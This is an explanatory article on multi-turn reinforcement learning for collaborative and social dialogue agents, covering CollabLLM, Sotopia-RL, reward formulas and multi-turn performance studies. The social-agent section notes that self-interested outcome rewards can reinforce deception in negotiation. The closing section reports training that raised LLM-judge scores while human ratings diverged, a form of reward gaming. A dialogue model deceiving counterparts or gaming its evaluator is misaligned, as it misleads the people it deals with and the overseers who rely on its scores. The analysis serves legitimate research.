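# Multi-turn reinforcement learning for collaborative and social dialogue agents

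## Why rewarding one reply at a time falls short

Multi-turn reinforcement learning trains language models on how a whole conversation turns out. Reinforcement learning lets a system act, scores the result, and makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. Chatbot developers have mostly applied it to single replies, where the model answers a prompt, receives a score, and moves on to the next prompt. This suits requests that contain everything the model needs, but many don't. People who ask for help leave out details that matter or have not yet worked out what they want, and people who bargain withhold information on purpose. How good a reply is then depends partly on what the other party does next, which a score for the reply alone doesn't measure.

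Two lines of research try to fix this. One trains assistants that help a user write a document or solve a problem. For example, *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply by simulating the conversation that might follow it. The other trains social agents that negotiate with, persuade or accommodate someone else. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), for example, scores each utterance after the conversation has ended. Both lines use the same description of a conversation.

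### A conversation as a decision problem

A turn is one message from one party, and an utterance is the text of a turn. An episode, or trajectory, is one complete conversation. The policy is the language model being trained, seen as a rule that picks a reply based on the conversation so far.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem. At step $t$, the policy observes the history $o_t = \{u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_t\}$, made up of the user's messages $u$ and its own earlier replies $a$, and picks a reply $a_t$. The user then writes $u_{t+1}$, the history grows, and the policy picks again. What the user writes depends on an intent $z$, such as "make this text shorter without losing the legal points", which the policy never observes. This is a partially observable Markov decision process in which the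 user is the environment, which takes in an action and returns the next situation.

Since $z$ is hidden, a reply both gives the user something and affects the information the policy will have one turn later. Training on single replies rewards only what the reply gives the user.

Training takes far more conversations than people can supply, so researchers usually replace the person with a language model called a user simulator. Another language model, called an LLM judge, often scores replies or conversations against written criteria. Suh and colleagues give the judge $z$ as well as the conversation, so it can check whether the assistant met a need that the user never fully spelled out.

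A single-turn reward scores one reply, regardless of what happens afterwards. An outcome reward gives the whole episode one score. A turn-level reward scores each of the policy's utterances separately, and those scores may depend on later turns. Turning an outcome reward into turn-level scores requires credit assignment, which means deciding how much each turn contributed to the outcome.

### Helping a user and dealing with a counterpart

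An assistant shares its user's goal. The intent $z$ is hidden only because the user has not stated it, and the user will normally answer a sensible question. The assistant succeeds when the user gets what they wanted.

A social agent deals with a counterpart that has its own private goals. Yu and colleagues describe the agent as choosing an utterance from the dialogue history and its own private goal, without seeing the counterpart's goals, beliefs or emotions. The counterpart may have good reason to hide these, and one party's gain can be the other's loss. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can get an agent a better result in a negotiation, whereas a wrong step in a mathematics problem usually spoils the answer. An outcome reward that measures only the agent's own goal will therefore reinforce deception when it works. The reward's designer has to decide how much the counterpart's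 interests count, a choice that barely arises for an assistant with a single user.

Single-turn scores are misleading in this setting too. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a seller who opens with too high a price. The opening looks bad by itself but may be part of a strategy that raises the final price.

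### What standard training rewards

The usual recipe for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a model that predicts the reward of a reply, to those choices. The common assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,y) - r(c,y')\big)$$

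Here $c$ is the context, $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Raters split evenly when the two rewards are equal, and about 88% of them prefer the first reply when its reward is higher by 2. Training then adjusts the policy to produce replies with high $r$. This is a decision problem with a single step, so nothing that happens after the reply can change its score.

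Lang and colleagues consider a rater who must choose between a direct answer and a request for more information. The rater cannot know which is better without seeing how the user responds and how the model then uses the response, so better raters would not solve the problem.

A hypothetical example with made-up numbers shows how large an error this can cause. A user asks for a one-page article on composting without saying whether the readers are schoolchildren or town councillors. Both are equally likely, and nothing in the request indicates which. The policy can draft immediately and revise after the user reacts, or ask who the readers are and then draft. If an immediate draft happens to suit the readers, the final document scores 0.9. If it doesn't and has to be revised after the user objects, the final document scores 0.5. Asking first yields 0.9 in either case, minus 0.05 for the user's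 trouble.

| Strategy (all numbers invented) | First reply scored alone | Second reply scored alone | Sum | Whole conversation, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, then revise | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.70 |
| Ask, then draft | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.85 |

A policy trained on the first reply's score learns to draft. Adding the second score doesn't help, because drafting still has the higher total, 1.6 to 1.2, and still produces the worse article. Wu and colleagues make the more general point that high single-turn rewards at every turn need not lead to a high final reward.

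It would be a mistake to conclude that assistants should simply ask more. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of asking a question $a$, given the history $h$, as

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

where $o$ is the user's answer, $y$ is the final product and $U$ is its worth to the user. The left-hand term is the best result the assistant can expect once it has the answer, and the right-hand term is the best it can expect without it. In the composting case these are 0.9 and 0.7, so the question is worth 0.2 and costs 0.05. Had the user written "for the school newsletter", the difference would be close to zero and the question a nuisance. M R and colleagues trained an assistant for image generation against simulated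 users and then tried it on 76 people in a preregistered study. These people matched a reference image more closely than with the untrained assistant, and the trained one asked them fewer questions.

### Carrying a late score back to an early reply

To train on the last column of the table, an algorithm has to connect a score that arrives at the end with a choice made at the start. The basic quantity is the discounted return from step $t$,

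$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

which adds up the rewards from that point on. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. With an outcome reward only the last term differs from zero, and every reply in the episode inherits the same final score, slightly reduced the earlier it came.

A value function, $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$, estimates the average return from situation $s$ if the policy stays the same. The Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, is the same average when the next reply is fixed as $a$. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better that reply is than the policy's average reply. If the policy in the composting case asks half the time and drafts half the time, its value at the start is 0.775 without discounting. The question then has an advantage of +0.075 and the draft has −0.075. Under single-turn scores,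 the value is 0.55 and the signs flip, so the draft has an advantage of +0.25 and the question has −0.25.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used way of acting on such numbers. A second network learns the value function, and the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of the utterance under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. A positive advantage pushes that probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The clip removes the incentive to move it by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ in one update, which keeps a few freak episodes from wrecking the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, train social agents like this with $\epsilon = 0.2$, and give all the tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) of an utterance the same advantage.

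Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value network. It samples a group of attempts from the same starting point and compares each reward with the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

This removes the need for a separate network but leaves more noise. In a group of four composting conversations, suppose two drafted (scoring 0.9 and 0.5) and two asked (0.85 each). The lucky draft gets the strongest upward push, 0.78 against 0.47 for each question, while the unlucky draft gets −1.72. The combined pushes favour asking, even though the strongest upward push favours drafting. Wang and colleagues add that in long dialogues, one conversation may be close to agreement and another close to collapse at the same turn number, so a single group average is a poor baseline for both.

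Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs, a chosen reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$ to the same history $x$. It needs no separate reward model during the update. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ controls how closely the policy stays to that copy. Minimising the loss makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Nothing in the formula requires the choice to rest on the reply alone. If the pairs come from comparing how conversations ended, the clarifying question becomes the chosen reply and the immediate draft the rejected one. The same goes for PPO and GRPO: each can serve short-sighted or long-sighted training,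 depending on the reward that goes in.

### How much models lose over several turns

The composting numbers are made up, but models do measurably worse in conversations of this kind. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 tasks from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. Across 15 models and six types of task, performance fell by 39% on average compared with a single complete message. When the models received the same pieces together in one bulleted list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models mainly became less consistent rather than less able. Their near-best runs, at the 90th percentile, got 16% worse, while the gap between near-best and near-worst runs on the same task more than doubled. In a smaller experiment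 with two models, the problem appeared even when a task was split over just two turns.

Laban and colleagues traced the problem to models proposing complete answers too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and relying on those first attempts even after better information arrived. One would expect roughly this behavior from a policy rewarded for giving a finished answer immediately. But the experiment did not vary how the models were trained, so it cannot show that single-turn rewards are the cause.

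Newer models do somewhat better. When Laban's team reran the test in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) had the simulated user also revise details and switch tasks. After six such changes, GPT-5.5 dropped from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics. Results on software repair varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84%, while three of the nine models fell to zero, at least in part because agents used up their allowance of tool calls.

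The most recent measurement looks worse at first sight. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reports a fall from 91.7% to 55.4% across eight models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Scores fell another 4.4 points when the user asked two extra questions about a requirement, though the questions changed nothing in the task. Some models' scores held up much better on coding. Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed at 99% there, but the two extra questions brought it down to 68%. The overall figure deserves some caution because five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on database queries, which looks more like a ceiling in the test than the same weakness in all five.

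All these numbers come from simulated users. Laban and colleagues think their own results understate the problem, because their simulator never goes off topic and always supplies the missing facts in the end. But few people reveal a request one fact at a time, so the results may also overstate it.

This particular failure also has a simpler remedy than outcome rewards. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training on a model's own single-turn answers closes most of the gap on these piecemeal tasks. With a related method, Chen and colleagues raised accuracy by 10.8 points on average across four models. These results make sense because the missing facts arrive whatever the model does, so it mostly has to wait and then put them together. The case for rewarding whole conversations is stronger where the model has to draw the facts out, or where the other party can refuse.

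### The work before 2025

Researchers trained dialogue policies with reinforcement learning long before current chatbots. Early systems handled narrow jobs such as booking travel. They practised on simulators that followed hand-written rules because, then as now, learning by trial and error took too many conversations to try on people. Researchers also designed the rewards by hand. For example, Lang and colleagues cite 2016 work by Li and colleagues that rewarded replies for being coherent and easy to answer.

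With large language models, a reward at the end of a conversation has to be propagated back through a great many tokens. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, found that one token-by-token method took more than ten days to converge on a task. Treating each utterance as a single action shortens the sequence of actions but leaves an enormous number of possible actions to choose from. ArCHer uses a value function that learns over whole utterances and can reuse stored conversations, and a policy that chooses the tokens within each utterance and receives that utterance's estimated advantage as its reward. On a range of simulated tasks, it needed about a hundredth as much data as methods such as PPO, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

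Lang and colleagues instead based the feedback on whole conversations, using a language model with written principles to compare two complete conversations. Their algorithm looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats in such comparisons, and they proved that it converges to one in small problems with a finite list of states. In a simulated lesson between a teacher and a student, it beat the single-turn baselines. This is direct evidence for judging whole conversations, though the model was small and the experiment involved no human students.

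*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) introduced REFUEL, which trains the policy so that its preference between two replies matches the difference in the rewards that follow them. REFUEL learns from conversations the policy produced itself, and the paper compares it with the common shortcut of optimising only the last reply in a recorded dialogue. The paper describes PPO, already hard to scale for single replies, as even less practical over many turns.

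Work from 2025 and 2026 kept the idea that a reply should be valued by what it leads to, but varied the training methods. CollabLLM simulates a few turns ahead instead of using a learned value function as ArCHer does. Sotopia-RL keeps the utterance as its unit but updates the policy one reply at a time with GRPO. Suh and colleagues use GRPO with one score for the whole conversation, and SocialRL returns to PPO and a value network. The bigger change was that language models replaced rule-based simulators as the conversation partner, and LLM judges took over much of the scoring. This let training move from booking flights to writing articles and settling quarrels, where nobody can write down the rules in advance.

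## Scoring a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation

In CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues estimate how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. They continue the conversation from that reply several times with a user simulator, score each resulting conversation, and average the scores. This average, called the multiturn-aware reward, applies to a single reply, so it works with PPO, DPO or another method built for single replies.

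### From a candidate reply to a score

Each training conversation has a hidden goal $g$, such as a published article that the simulated user wants to end up with. Given the history $h$, which ends in a user message, the scoring runs as follows:

1. The assistant model writes two or more candidate replies.
2. The user simulator reads the history plus one candidate $m$ and writes the user's next message. The assistant answers, the simulator responds, and so on for a window of $w$ exchanges. An exchange is one user message and the reply to it (Wu and colleagues call this pair a turn).
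3. The same candidate gets $N$ separate continuations, which differ because both models pick their words partly at random.
4. A reward function $R^*$ scores each conversation as a whole, from the first message to the end of the window.
5. The mean of the $N$ scores is the candidate's reward.

With $f$ standing for a continuation, this is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h, m)}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^*(h, m, f_i \mid g)$$

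Wu and colleagues call drawing continuations "forward sampling". They use $w = 2$ and $N = 3$ for all three tasks: editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. They limit the window only because running every continuation to its natural end for every reply would cost too much money.

The simulated user is GPT-4o-mini with a role-playing prompt. The prompt instructs it to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes, stick to the task, and end the chat once it is satisfied or the assistant can't help any further. For document-writing tasks, the prompt also contains the finished article the user is supposed to want. This user can answer almost any question about the goal, which makes questions more useful than they would be with someone who hasn't decided what they want.

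### What goes into the score

The score of a conversation $t$ has three parts:

$$R^*(t \mid g) \simeq \underbrace{S(\mathrm{Extract}(t),\, y_g)}_{\text{task success}} \;-\; \underbrace{\min[\lambda \cdot \mathrm{TokenCount}(t),\, 1]}_{\text{length penalty}} \;+\; \underbrace{R_{\mathrm{LLM}}(t)}_{\text{interactivity}}$$

For task success, $\mathrm{Extract}$ pulls the final product out of the conversation and $S$ compares it with a reference $y_g$. For documents, $S$ is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the document shares with the reference. For code, $S$ checks whether the program passes its tests, and for mathematics, whether the answer is right.

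The length penalty stands for the user's effort in reading and writing. Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics, so a thousand tokens add 0.1 or 0.5 to the penalty. The penalty is capped at 1 so that it doesn't outweigh everything else when a conversation is very long. It reaches the cap at 10,000 tokens for documents but at only 2,000 for code and mathematics. That looks low for mathematics, where the assistants produced between 2,370 and 3,400 tokens per conversation on average in the simulated tests. Tokens past the cap add no further penalty. The window keeps many training conversations too short to reach the cap, so it's hard to say how often this happened.

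An LLM judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1. Under the printed rubric, an assistant that asks all the relevant questions gets the top mark, and one that asks few gets the bottom mark. A question can therefore raise the reward by improving the final product, but also simply by being asked. Wu and colleagues say on their project page that asking is not always better than answering and that repeated questions without progress are inefficient, but only the other two reward terms discourage such questions.

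This example combines the parts of the score, using the penalty for documents, to compare two replies to a request for an article on composting. One reply is an immediate draft, and the other is a question about who the readers are.

| Continuation (all numbers invented) | Task success | Tokens | Penalty | Interactivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, first | 0.40 | 2,400 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
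| Draft, second | 0.30 | 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Draft, third | 0.32 | 2,700 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Question, first | 0.42 | 1,800 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Question, second | 0.36 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Question, third | 0.00 | 900 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The draft averages 0.27 and the question 0.57. In the last row, the assistant kept asking questions until the window ended, so there was no article to score. That conversation still scores higher than the best of the three that began with a draft, because it was short and the judge rated it highly. Without the interactivity term, the averages would be 0.07 and 0.10, and the question's lead would shrink from 0.30 to 0.03.

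### What one score costs

Writing the candidate takes one model call. Each continuation then takes $w$ calls for the user's messages, $w$ for the assistant's replies and one for the judge, so a scored reply costs

$$1 + N(2w + 1)$$

calls, or 16 with Wu and colleagues' settings. It costs less if the simulated user ends the chat early, and more if a model is needed to extract the final document. A window of one exchange would cost 10 calls and a window of three 22, while judging the reply by itself costs 2. The later calls are also the more expensive ones, because both models have to reread a growing conversation.

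A conversation of five exchanges with two candidate replies at each step takes about 160 calls, compared with 11 to generate a single conversation and judge it at the end. The extra calls produce a separate score for each of ten replies, whereas the single judgment gives all five replies the same score. In ArCHer, Zhou and colleagues instead use a trained value network that can score a new reply without simulating the rest of the conversation. The network can be wrong about replies unlike those it has seen, while forward sampling gathers new evidence about each reply but requires new simulations every time.

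verl's *Recipe* (2025) documents a later version of CollabLLM in an open-source training library. It uses GRPO, and a group of eight replies would cost 128 calls at the original settings. The example script for mathematics also charges 0.0001 per token, a fifth of the penalty in the paper.

### Turning the scores into training

Wu and colleagues first built a dataset with GPT-4o as the assistant and GPT-4o-mini as the user. At each step GPT-4o wrote several replies, and the one with the highest multiturn-aware reward stayed in the conversation. The simulated user then answered it, and the process repeated until the conversation ended. This produced 500 training conversations per task, averaging about five exchanges each.

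They then trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. To save computing resources, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

| Version | Starting point | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | The top-ranked GPT-4o replies, by imitation |
| Offline DPO | Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs of higher- and lower-ranked GPT-4o replies |
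| PPO | The supervised version | Its own replies, with newly simulated scores |
| Online DPO | The offline DPO version | Pairs of its own replies, with newly simulated scores |

In the simulated tests, PPO scored higher than online DPO on documents and code but lower on mathematics, so the results don't settle which is better.

In the offline versions, GPT-4o writes the continuations, so the score measures how good a reply is if GPT-4o continues the conversation. A clarifying question helps only if the assistant uses the answer well, and an 8-billion-parameter model may not. Online training removes this mismatch because the model being trained also writes the continuations. The offline versions also learn by imitating or comparing replies from a much stronger model, so beating the original Llama isn't by itself evidence that the reward works. Comparing different rewards, as the ablation below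 does, is a better test.

Three continuations per reply also leave a good deal of noise. In the document data, the chosen replies had an average reward of 0.312 and the rejected ones 0.246. But ranking noisy estimates produces a gap even when the replies are equally good. For two replies of identical quality whose estimates each have a standard error $s$, with normally distributed errors, the average gap between winner and loser is

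$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,s$$

A standard error of 0.06 would be enough to produce the whole gap, which is plausible because the rewards in this dataset have a standard deviation of about 0.1. The gaps for code (0.494 against 0.207) and mathematics (0.863 against 0.547) are larger, but so are the standard deviations, at 0.5 or more. These gaps are therefore weak evidence that the rankings are accurate. The rankings can still be useful, since training can average out noise over thousands of pairs.

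DPO has another problem with this reward, because it ignores how much better the winning reply scored. In the previous section's composting example, a draft scored 0.9 or 0.5 depending on luck, and asking first always scored 0.85. Each simulated user has one fixed goal, so the draft wins by 0.05 in half the conversations and the question wins by 0.35 in the other half. DPO's loss on an even split is lowest when the model's relative preference between the two replies stays where it started, so the model learns nothing. PPO uses the scores themselves, so it would learn to ask, because asking has the higher average. Real data usually won't split so evenly, but when the user's goal is hidden, a guess is often slightly better than asking and sometimes much worse.

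### Does looking further ahead help?

Wu and colleagues compared six rewards on document editing. Three score the reply immediately: an LLM judge's rating of how helpful the reply is, task success alone, and the full formula with $w = 0$, meaning no continuation. The other three are the multiturn-aware reward with windows of one, two and three exchanges.

Rewards with lookahead did better than immediate rewards on all three measures (BLEU, length and interactivity). Longer windows generally helped too, and Wu and colleagues chose a window of two exchanges to balance quality against computation. The cleanest comparison is between $w = 0$ and the longer windows, because only the lookahead changes. The other two immediate rewards also leave out the interactivity term, so models trained on them would be expected to do worse on interactivity.

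BLEU for all six lies between 0.36 and 0.38, so the choice of reward barely changed how close the documents came to their references. Interactivity varied more, from roughly 0.5 to 0.7, and the assistant's text ranged from about 1,840 to 2,190 tokens per conversation. On this task, looking ahead mostly changed how interactive and how long the conversations were. I expect a larger effect on the finished product in tasks where a wrong guess makes it fail, such as writing code that has to pass tests, but the ablation covers only documents.

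*Regressing the Relative Future* makes a second comparison of this kind, also with simulated users. One version of its training improved only the last reply of each conversation, while the full method, REFUEL, improved replies at every point according to how the conversation ended. Both used the same basic update rule and trained on the policy's own conversations. GPT-4 then compared their replies with those of the untrained model. At the first reply, both versions won 55.2% of the time. At the fourth, the full method won 57.2% of the time and the other version 52.4%. The benefit appeared later in the conversation, as expected, but it could come from training on more of the replies as well as from looking ahead.

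A coding example from Wu and colleagues shows how the rewards can favor different replies. A simulated user asks for a function that tokenizes a text file (splits it into words) with NLTK, a Python library for language processing. An ordinary model immediately writes a complete function that also converts the text to lowercase and removes punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The user later objects to some of this, but the final code is still wrong. The CollabLLM model first asks which version of NLTK the user has, which tokenizer to use and whether to handle errors, and checks that punctuation should stay. The user doesn't know the version, so that question doesn't help, but the other answers lead to code that passes every test.

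The helpfulness judge rates the complete function above the questions, presumably because it looks like finished work. Both replies score zero on task success alone, since one contains wrong code and the other contains none. Adding length and interactivity puts the questions slightly ahead. The multiturn-aware reward puts them far ahead, especially with windows of two or three exchanges, which leave time for the user to answer and the model to write the code. Wu and colleagues picked this one case to illustrate how the reward can work, so it isn't evidence of how often it does.

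### Is the reward causal?

Wu and colleagues also claim that their reward differs in kind from earlier ones. In an appendix, they describe three earlier methods as "fundamentally correlational": ArCHer, REFUEL, and the preference-based method from *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Lang and colleagues, 2024). They argue that these methods assign rewards to finished conversations and train models to imitate replies that did well in the past, whereas CollabLLM intervenes on the reply and estimates its counterfactual impact.

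It helps to write the multiturn-aware reward in the ordinary terms of reinforcement learning. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the Q-function of a reply is

$$Q^{\pi,U}(h, m) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^*(h, m, f)\big]$$

where the policy $\pi$ and the simulated user $U$ write the continuation $f$ all the way to the end of the conversation. The multiturn-aware reward estimates the same quantity for a known goal, with two shortcuts. It replaces the expectation with the mean of three samples, and it scores the conversation after two exchanges as though it had ended there. In other words, it is a truncated Monte Carlo estimate, which means an average over random trials that stop early. If the benefit of a reply arrives in the third exchange, the estimate misses it.

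Reinforcement learning researchers have estimated Q-functions for decades, so the question is whether the other three methods estimate something less causal. Correlation and causation can certainly come apart. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, use the example of visits to the doctor, which go along with illness although skipping the visit makes nobody healthier. In the notation of causal inference,

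$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{visit}) > P(\text{ill} \mid do(\text{visit}))$$

where $do$ means that someone sets the variable from outside instead of just observing it. Such gaps arise from confounders, which are unobserved common causes of the action and the outcome.

For a language model's reply, a confounder would have to influence the words of the reply without passing through the conversation. The policy has no such channel. It picks its reply from the history plus some random sampling. The user's hidden goal affects how things turn out, but it can reach the policy only through what the user has written. Once the history is fixed, therefore,

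$$P(R^* \mid h, m) = P(R^* \mid h, do(m))$$

and observing what follows a reply is as good as intervening. Schulte and Poupart prove the general result, which requires the observed evidence to include all the direct causes of the action. They argue that this holds whenever an agent learns from its own experience, including experience it has stored and reuses later.

All three methods that Wu and colleagues criticise can learn in this way. ArCHer's main version fits its value network to conversations that its own policy produced. Shani and colleagues compare conversations that the policy itself has held, and use those preferences to define a Q-function for individual replies. REFUEL is the closest to CollabLLM. It goes back to a shared history, draws two replies from the current policy, and plays each conversation out to the end. The difference between the final rewards is an unbiased estimate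 of the difference between the two replies' Q-values. *Regressing the Relative Future* calls these continuations counterfactual. If CollabLLM intervenes on replies, then REFUEL does too, although it uses one full continuation per reply where CollabLLM uses three shortened ones.

Imitation of past successes doesn't describe these methods well. It fits CollabLLM's supervised version better, because that version imitates the top-ranked replies in a stored dataset.

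The appendix derives the causal reading from front-door adjustment, which doesn't fit the problem. As *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, front-door adjustment is for cases with an unobserved confounder, where the action affects the outcome only through something observable in between. For an action $x$, an intermediate variable $k$ and an outcome $y$, the standard formula is

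$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_k P(k \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid k, x')\, P(x')$$

The inner sum averages over all possible actions, which removes the confounder's influence. The equation in the appendix has no such sum and reduces to the average reward given the history. As printed, it also omits the reply from the conditions, although the surrounding text shows it belongs there. Because there is no confounder to remove, the plain average is the correct causal quantity. Wu and colleagues reach the right answer, but the same reasoning applies to the methods they contrast with their own.

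Their criticism would apply to training on other people's records. Suppose a company trains a model on transcripts from support staff who could see each customer's account. When the account shows a simple problem, the staff ask few questions and the case ends well. Questions will then be correlated with bad outcomes in the transcripts, and a model that never sees the accounts could learn that asking does harm. Schulte and Poupart describe a similar case in driving, where the demonstrator reacts to the brake lights of the car ahead but the learner's data don't include them. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) shows that sequence models can go wrong in a related way when they act, because they treat their own actions as evidence about the hidden fact, as if someone who knew it had chosen those actions. ArCHer's offline variant could run into this with the wrong data, and so could offline DPO on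 human transcripts.

"Counterfactual" is also a stronger word than the method needs. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes questions about seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what tends to follow a clarifying question, and doing covers what will happen if the assistant asks one. Imagining covers what would have happened in a particular past conversation, such as whether a user who gave up after receiving a draft would have stayed if the assistant had asked a clarifying question. Answering that requires holding fixed everything the failure revealed about that user. Forward sampling draws a fresh response from the simulator each time, so it answers questions about doing, which are all that training requires.

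Branching lets CollabLLM compare replies more precisely. The replies follow the same history, so earlier luck can't favour one of them. A single score for a whole conversation mixes the effect of each reply with the effects of all the others. Both approaches can find the better reply when averaged over enough conversations, but using a single score may require many more of them. REFUEL has the same advantage as CollabLLM and also requires the extra simulation.

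All the interventions in CollabLLM's training happen inside the simulator, so they measure a reply's effect on GPT-4o-mini playing a user. The only intervention on real people was a study that randomly assigned 201 participants to whole assistants rather than to individual replies.

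## Scoring each utterance after the conversation has ended

CollabLLM simulates several continuations of the conversation for every reply it scores, whereas Sotopia-RL runs each conversation once, to the end. A language model then rates how much each utterance contributed to the result. A reward model learns to predict those ratings from the conversation so far, and the policy is then trained to maximize the predicted ratings. Yu and colleagues designed Sotopia-RL for agents with private goals who talk to each other in SOTOPIA, a simulated world.

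### The SOTOPIA environment

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) contains 90 scenarios and 40 characters, which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers checked by hand. Two agents, each either a language model or a person, play characters in a scenario and try to reach their goals. In one scenario, both agents know that the seller is asking $100 for an antique chair, but neither knows the other's goal. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90, so they can't both fully succeed.

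Each character has an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. Agents playing friends, relatives or romantic partners see everything in each other's profiles except the secret, acquaintances see a few public facts, and strangers see nothing. Goals are always private. On its turn an agent can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, stay silent or leave. The episode ends when one agent leaves or after 20 turns, which gives each agent at most ten.

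An LLM judge then scores each agent on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent reached its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the agent behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned something new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship got better or worse |
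| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave its secret away |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke laws or norms |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven dimensions. Two of them can't rise above zero, and the highest possible average is 40/7, or about 5.7, so an overall score of 3.8 is about two-thirds of the maximum.

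Goal completion is the main measure, and the one on which GPT-4's scores best matched human ratings. Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers rate 200 episodes and compared their scores with GPT-4's. For characters played by models, the correlation was 0.71 for goal completion, 0.56 for relationship and 0.33 for knowledge. Sotopia-RL later built its reward from these three dimensions. It uses a newer judge, GPT-4o, but a third of the reward still comes from knowledge, on which GPT-4's scores correlated weakly with people's.

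Most results in this line of work come from a hard subset of tasks. Zhou and colleagues estimated the best score any model might reach on each task (the average plus three standard deviations) and the worst GPT-4 might get (its average minus three standard deviations), then kept the 20 tasks with the widest gap. On these, GPT-4 averaged 4.85 for goal completion when it talked to people, and people who talked to GPT-4 averaged 5.95. One reason for the difference was GPT-4's opening offers when bargaining. As a buyer with a target of $454, it sometimes offered exactly $454 at the start, so any concession meant paying more than its target, while a human buyer opened at $400. The mistake is in the first message but its effect appears only in the final price, so credit assignment has to connect the two.

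Later papers use 14 hard scenarios instead of 20 tasks. Both counts may describe the same selection, since a task is a scenario with a particular pair of characters, so several tasks can share a scenario. Yu and colleagues run each of the 14 scenarios with ten pairs of characters, for a total of 140 episodes.

### Learning from whole conversations and from segments

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a model in this environment with a much simpler form of credit assignment. GPT-4 wrote new scenarios, played both agents, and rated how close each agent came to its goal. Mistral-7B, a small open model, then learned to imitate every utterance of the highly rated GPT-4 agents, a step called behaviour cloning. In a second stage, called self-reinforcement, Mistral-7B talked to itself and imitated its own highest-rated conversations.

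On the hard scenarios, GPT-4 rated the resulting small model at 5.71 for goal completion, close to the 5.89 it gave itself. Human raters saw a larger difference, giving the trained model 4.29 and GPT-4 5.25. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-4's scores and human scores widened as they trained the model towards higher GPT-4 scores. Any later method that trains on ratings of this kind could have the same problem.

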